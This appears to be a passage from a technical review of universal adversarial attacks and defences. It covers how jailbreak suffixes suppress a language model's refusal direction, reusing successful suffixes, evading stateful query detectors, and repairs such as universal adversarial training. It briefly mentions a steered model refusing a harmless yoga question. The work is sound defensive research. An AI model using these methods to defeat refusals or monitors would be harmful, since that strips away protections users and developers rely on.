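Dominance describes how strongly a suffix affects the last tokens, but not what it changes there. Arditi and colleagues offer an answer. They compared a model's activations, the lists of numbers at each token, for harmful and harmless requests. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages:

r = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests.

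They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing it from a model's activations made the model answer harmful requests it normally refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

They then tested one suffix on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests. Without a suffix, the activations pointed strongly along r, and a random suffix of the same length hardly changed this. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests. The eight attention heads (separate units within the attention step) that contributed most to r shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The test covered only one suffix and one model, but the result fits the pattern that Ben-Tov and colleagues later found across hundreds of suffixes.

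#### Why one direction would make many requests vulnerable

Harmful requests, such as one about malware and another about forged documents, have little in common as text. But if a model relies on the same internal signal to refuse them all, anything that weakens that signal weakens every refusal.

A simple model makes this more precise. Let sᵢ be the strength of the refusal signal for request i, and suppose that the model refuses when sᵢ is above a threshold t. Suffix j reduces the signal by an amount pⱼ, its push. The attack succeeds if

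sᵢ − t < pⱼ.

The left-hand side is the request's margin, which is like an image's distance from the decision boundary. If four requests have margins of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a suffix with a push of 2.5 works on two of them, and one with a push of 4.5 works on all four. A suffix's universality is the share of requests whose margins are smaller than the suffix's push. As with a linear classifier, every input has the same weak direction, and inputs differ only in their distance from the boundary.

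There is reason to expect the push to be similar for every request, though it need not be identical. The suffix is always the same text in the same place, just before the template tokens, and when the suffix is dominant, the request has little influence on those tokens.

Ball and colleagues tested these ideas on four open models. For each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave a cross-input matrix with 990,000 entries. As the simple model predicts, some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others, which the simple model can explain if the original request had an unusually large margin.

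Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other. A suffix's push away from the refusal direction mattered much more. With the other measures at their average values, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. On Vicuna-13B, the strength of the refusal signal before the attack mattered more than the push.

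However, the simple model leaves out a good deal. Ball and colleagues' full set of measures, which includes movement perpendicular to the refusal direction, explained 50% to 69% of the variation on three models but only 19% on Llama 3.2. Changing the search to favour a larger push raised the average success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%, but giving the push too much weight made the suffixes worse than before.

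### More than one direction

Later work has kept the idea of an internal refusal signal but dropped the claim that it has a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for other directions that control refusal. They found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose positively weighted combinations, which form a cone, all controlled refusal too.

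Perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms, because removing one often weakened the other in later layers. The researchers therefore looked for directions that stay unchanged when the others are removed, and found several. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together overcame refusal more often than removing the single direction found by Arditi and colleagues. Text can also weaken these directions, and suffixes optimised to weaken one of them succeeded 36% of the time.

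Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also studied refusals unrelated to safety, such as refusals of requests that are incomplete or ask for something the model can't do. They computed directions for 11 sets of prompts. On Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any one of the directions increased refusals in almost the same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal.

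Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety sets. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core but also have distinct parts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise separates refusals due to missing knowledge from those on safety grounds, and finds that adding either direction has a much larger effect in Llama models than in Gemma models.

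Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful. This may explain why some earlier researchers found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness, while Arditi and colleagues found a large change in the refusal direction.

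*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in models that write out their reasoning before answering, refusal depends on both the internal activations and the written reasoning. Changing the activations has less effect if the reasoning stays the same. A suffix that controls the last tokens before the model starts writing may therefore have less control over the final answer, which comes after a long stretch of reasoning.

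These revisions weaken the argument for a shared weakness but don't refute it. A few directions can still control refusal across many requests, so a suffix that suppresses one of them should work widely, though it may fail where another direction also causes refusal. That would be consistent with the results on Gemma2-2B, where the strongest suffixes worked on up to 60% of requests. An attack that exploits a mechanism shared by many requests in one model may also fail on other models. For example, some images jailbroke one vision-language model on many requests but did not affect the other models.

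### Reusing earlier successes

Attackers already reuse information from one request to the next when they attack language models. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe several attacks that start their search from text that has worked before, and found in their own tests that suffixes started this way have high dominance from the beginning. *SALSA* (2026) describes another approach, in which generators trained on successful suffixes propose new ones for a request without a fresh search.

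Both methods have counterparts in attacks on images, where an attacker may start from an old perturbation or train a network to propose new ones. However, *SALSA* notes that suffixes optimised for one request can fit it too closely and transfer poorly, especially when the attacker sees only the target's outputs. Wertheizer and colleagues saw signs of the same problem on Mistral, where suffixes that met GCG's objective less well worked on 71% of other requests, compared with 46% for those that met it better. Suffixes chosen for success on many requests should therefore make a better attack prior than suffixes chosen for success on one.

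## What can defenders do about shared weaknesses?

If many inputs share a weakness, one repair may remove it for all of them. Experiments with universal perturbations suggest that this works if the defender keeps updating the perturbations as the network changes. The repair gives much less protection against an attacker who makes a separate perturbation for each input.

### Training on a fixed set of perturbations

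Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the first attempt at a repair, on VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network and trained it for five more passes through the data. Each training picture had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten, at the lowest strength that changed the network's label for that picture. They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network, with the same size limit of 10. It fooled the network on 76.2% of validation pictures, down from 93.7% before retraining. A second round, with ten new perturbations, gave 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring the rate below 76.2%.

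Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) suggest in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that the network overfits to the fixed set of ten patterns. It learns to resist those, but the attacker can compute another.

### Updating the perturbation during training

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, let the perturbation δ change along with the network:

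1. Add the current δ to every picture in a batch.
2. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on these pictures.
3. Change δ to increase the average error on the batch, and cut it back to the budget.
4. Move on to the next batch, keeping δ.

This training method takes about twice as long as ordinary training. The researchers tested each trained CIFAR-10 network with a newly computed universal perturbation and with PGD, which makes a separate perturbation for each picture. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255.

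| Training | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy, universal perturbation | Accuracy, separate perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, one gradient step per picture | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, seven gradient steps per picture | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

Universal adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.7 percentage points, and the new universal perturbation then lowered it by only another 1.7. One repair therefore protected nearly all inputs against that perturbation. But perturbations made separately for each picture still reduced the network's accuracy to 17.2%. Most pictures kept a weakness, though the researchers found no single perturbation that could exploit many of these weaknesses at once. The remaining weaknesses may still be related, for example through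 a rule that a trained generator could learn, but these tests do not measure that.

On ImageNet, the repair caused a larger drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures. With a perturbation budget of 10, AlexNet's accuracy on these pictures fell from 56.4% to 49.5%, while its accuracy under a universal attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%. A faster version updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient computation, so it takes almost no extra time. Its accuracy was 48.4% on unaltered pictures and 28.3% under attack.

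### Ordinary adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training also protects against universal perturbations, even though it never uses one. Mummadi and colleagues explain this with a simple inequality:

error on unaltered inputs ≤ error under the worst universal perturbation ≤ error under the worst separate perturbations.

An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for every input can also use the same one each time, so the best separate perturbations do at least as much damage as the best shared one. A defender who reduces the error under separate perturbations therefore also limits the error under a shared one. The drawback is that training a network to resist perturbations that would work on only one picture lowers its accuracy. In Shafahi and colleagues' test, seven-step adversarial training lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points and took about four times as much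 computation as universal adversarial training.

*Shared adversarial training* divides each batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group. With one picture per group, it is the same as ordinary adversarial training, and larger groups bring it closer to training on universal perturbations. The group size hardly affects the computing time. On CIFAR-10, a pass through the data took 189 seconds, compared with 3,118 seconds for the method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used on VGG-F.

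To measure robustness, Mummadi and colleagues looked for the smallest universal perturbation that made a network misclassify 75% of pictures. The sizes below are ℓ∞ budgets on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Perturbation size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, groups of 64 | No loss | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, groups of 64 | 90% | 44.1 |
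| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared, groups of 32 | No loss | 15.0 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared, groups of 32 | 72.7% | 25.6 |

At the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, the perturbation size needed to fool the network was only about 5 lower with ordinary adversarial training than with groups of 64. The perturbations that fooled the defended networks were large enough to see clearly, though a better attack might succeed with smaller ones.

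#### Protection against one attack at the expense of another

Training a network against perturbations shared across inputs can leave it weaker against perturbations made separately for each input. Mummadi and colleagues tested this on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which the network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The attacker wanted the network to output the labels of one particular street scene for every photograph. Two defended networks had similar accuracy on unaltered photographs. With ordinary adversarial training, the attacker needed a shared perturbation of size 62.5 or separate perturbations of size 11. With shared adversarial training, those sizes were 111.7 and 5.9.

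The researchers suggest that a perturbation made for one photograph can weaken what is already in it, such as the edge of a windowsill, whereas a universal perturbation can only add patterns, because it has to work on photographs the attacker has not seen. Shared training therefore mainly teaches the network to resist added patterns.

### Attacks prepared on another model

Adversarial training also blocks most universal perturbations that an attacker computes on an undefended surrogate. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested such perturbations on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The perturbations fooled three adversarially trained ResNets on about 1% of pictures, and four newer models, defended with more elaborate training, on about 0.2%. A strong white-box attack that makes a separate perturbation for each picture fooled the three ResNets on 43% to 51% of pictures.

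The low rates show that these networks no longer share the surrogate's weak directions. The networks may still have universal weaknesses of their own, because the researchers did not compute universal perturbations on them. Shafahi and colleagues did so on other defended networks and found that little universal weakness remained.

A defended model can also help attackers if they use it as a surrogate. Across the attacks and defended targets in *RobustBlack*, switching from ordinary to adversarially trained surrogates raised the success rate by about six percentage points on average. For one attack that combines surrogates with queries, the success rate against a highly robust model rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. The switch helped universal perturbations less consistently. Shafahi and colleagues saw a similar effect with perturbations made separately for each picture. A network with seven-step adversarial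 training correctly classified 84.1% of the pictures when the perturbations were made on an ordinary network, but 76.3% when they were made on the universally trained network. Publishing a defended model may therefore make similar models easier to attack.

### Repairing a finished network

A company that buys a trained network may not have the data or computing power to retrain it. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* describes a repair that uses at most 5% of the training data and took 7 to 36 minutes per network. The repair relies on the fact that a universal perturbation tends to dominate the image.

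The researchers convert the activations in a layer into shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and compute their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The entropy is high when many units are active to a similar degree and low when a few dominate. Universal perturbations made it unusually low in deep layers. The repair therefore alters clean pictures to lower this entropy and trains the network to label them correctly, without having to compute a universal perturbation.

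Averaged over seven networks, targeted perturbations succeeded on 79.4% of pictures before the repair and 2.8% after it. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about two percentage points. The researchers also compared several other defences, averaged over six networks:

| Defence | Targeted success after the repair | Change in accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Brief untargeted adversarial training | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
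| Training on ten known universal perturbations | 22.3% | None |
| TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training | 2.2% | −11.0 points |
| Selective feature regeneration, which adds new layers | 1.1% | −2.2 points |
| Limiting the size of the features | 55.9% | −7.3 points |

These figures probably overstate the protection, because the main tests appear to use perturbations computed on the original network, before the repair. A determined attacker would compute a new perturbation for the repaired network, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with VGG-F. Training on known perturbations did badly in that stricter test, although it looks fairly good in the table.

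### Detecting an attack from its queries

A company that runs a model as an online service can look for attacks by checking its queries for many near-copies of one picture, which ordinary users rarely send.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that stores each account's recent queries. It uses a network trained to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar stored queries and computes their average distance from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account and clears the stored queries.

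In tests on a CIFAR-10 model that returned only labels, the standard Boundary attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered the detector 288 times. NES, another standard attack, took 325,200 queries and triggered it 6,377 times. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can respond, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or about 289 of the Boundary attack's 14,720. It therefore caught these attacks almost as often as it could, and the attacker loses an account with each detection.

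An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise the queries. The most successful disguise used a network that changes how each picture looks without changing its label. With this disguise, the NES attack succeeded on 76% of attempts and triggered 97 detections on average. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, an attacker could avoid these detections by waiting for old queries to be deleted, but making one adversarial example would then take more than a year.

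Chen and colleagues set the threshold so the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone sent them in random order. Real users may upload several photographs of the same scene or frames from a video, so the false alarm rate could be higher in practice. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how many attack queries such detectors can catch. They describe a basic trade-off in which catching more attacks also raises more false alarms.

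#### Detectors that need only two similar queries

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares queries across all accounts, so an attacker gains little by opening new accounts. The detector computes a set of hashes, or short codes, from each picture. Nearly identical pictures share many of these codes, and a match with a single earlier query can be enough to raise an alarm.

One detector caught most of the attacks it was tested against within two to six queries. Detecting the Boundary attack took just under 40 queries on average, because that attack starts from a picture of a different class. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded. With Chen and colleagues' detector, attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, because that detector flagged fewer than 2% of their queries. *AdvQDet* (2024) also describes detection based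 on the single most similar earlier query.

### Does reuse make attacks harder to detect?

An attacker who reuses information needs fewer queries per picture, so these detectors have fewer queries to compare. Yin and colleagues' generator often succeeded on its first query, so many of its attacks would end before a detector that needs 50 earlier queries could respond. A detector that needs only one earlier query would still catch many of the longer searches, but when the first query succeeds, it has no earlier query to compare it with.

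Similar queries can reveal even a quick attack. Yin and colleagues' full method first sends the unaltered picture, to tune the surrogate, and then the very similar perturbed one. Leaving out the unaltered picture would make the attack only slightly less effective, since tuning on the target's answers helped only slightly.

An attacker may also leave traces while searching for a reusable perturbation. Yu and colleagues' label-only search took about 80 million queries, far more than the number of pictures in CIFAR-10, so it had to send similar versions of the same pictures many times. Willmott and colleagues designed their search to query each picture only once to avoid this. An attacker who prepares everything on a surrogate sends the target no queries beforehand.

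Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot catch attacks prepared this way, and they combine it with adversarial training on examples made for other models. This reduced the model's error on one set of transferred examples from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised its error on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

#### The repeated pattern

If the attacker adds the same perturbation to every picture, the perturbation can reveal the attack. A detector that compares whole pictures would probably miss it, because a dog and a bus still look different with the same faint pattern added, so the defender has to look for the pattern separately.

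A rough calculation suggests that a defender who already has a copy of a perturbation could detect queries that contain it by measuring how far each query extends in the perturbation's direction. A perturbation that changes every value of an ImageNet picture by 10 has an ℓ2 length of about 3,900, and a typical photograph has a length of about 50,000. An unrelated photograph would typically measure about 130 in the perturbation's direction, and the same photograph with the perturbation added would measure about 3,900.

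A defender without a copy of the perturbation could average many queries from the same account and subtract the average of ordinary photographs. The perturbation would keep its full length, while the content of N unrelated photographs would shrink by a factor of about √N. The two would be equally strong after about 170 queries, and averaging more queries would make the perturbation clearer. Real photographs have structure in common, so the defender might need more queries than this.

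*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) examines a related case, in which the attacker looks for one pattern that makes a model perform a different task. Finding this pattern in a black-box attack takes many similar queries, which a detector can look for by storing past queries. Faint universal perturbations should be harder to detect this way because they leave most of each picture unchanged.

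The attacker can also avoid repeating the pattern, for example by switching between several universal perturbations or shifting one sideways, which preserves part of its effect. Some earlier defences try to recognise a universal perturbation or remove it from the picture. Mummadi and colleagues similarly object that these defences assume the attacker does not know about them.

The table shows what one would expect from the way each detector works:

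| Attack | Detector that needs 50 similar queries | Detector that needs one similar query | Search for a repeated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from scratch, hundreds of queries per picture | Detects it | Detects it | Finds nothing |
| Trained generator, a few queries per picture | Often misses it | Misses it only if the first query succeeds | Probably finds little |
| Universal perturbation, one query per picture | Misses it | Misses it | Can find it |

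A universal perturbation avoids the published detectors, but a different check could catch it. A generator is harder to detect because it makes a new perturbation for each picture and often needs only one query. Adversarial training is a more promising defence against generators than detection, since Yin and colleagues' generator saved few queries against adversarially trained networks.

### Defending language models

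A developer who discovers an adversarial suffix can easily block that exact text, but the attacker can then look for another suffix. Training on ten known perturbations has the same weakness. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for a single small model. Weakening the mechanism behind all of them should protect the model better than blocking individual suffixes.

Their own repair limits how strongly a suffix can dominate the last tokens before the answer. It requires no further training, and it does not need to know which part of the prompt is the suffix:

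1. Find every connection through which attention carries information from the user's text to the template tokens before the answer.
2. Select the 1% of these connections with the highest attention scores.
3. Reduce what they carry to a tenth of its normal strength.

The researchers tested this on about 1,500 combinations of harmful requests and GCG suffixes. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

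| Model | Attack success, before → after | Change in MMLU score | Change in AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | −1.0 points | −2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | −0.7 points | −1.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |

The repair more than halved the suffixes' success rate on every model, with little loss of usefulness. This is good evidence that the suffixes share a mechanism, since one small change blocked many of them on many requests. However, the test used suffixes that the researchers had already made. An attacker who searches against the repaired model may find suffixes that spread their influence over more connections or take a different route. The developer would need to search for new attacks after the repair, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with VGG-F.

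An average success rate can also hide a serious shared weakness. Suppose a developer tests 100 suffixes on 100 requests and finds that 2% of the combinations succeed. Each suffix might work on two requests, or two suffixes might work on every request and the other 98 on none. In the second case, an attacker who finds either of the two working suffixes can get an answer to any of the requests with one query. Developers therefore need to know how many requests the best single attack works on, and how much effort it took to find.
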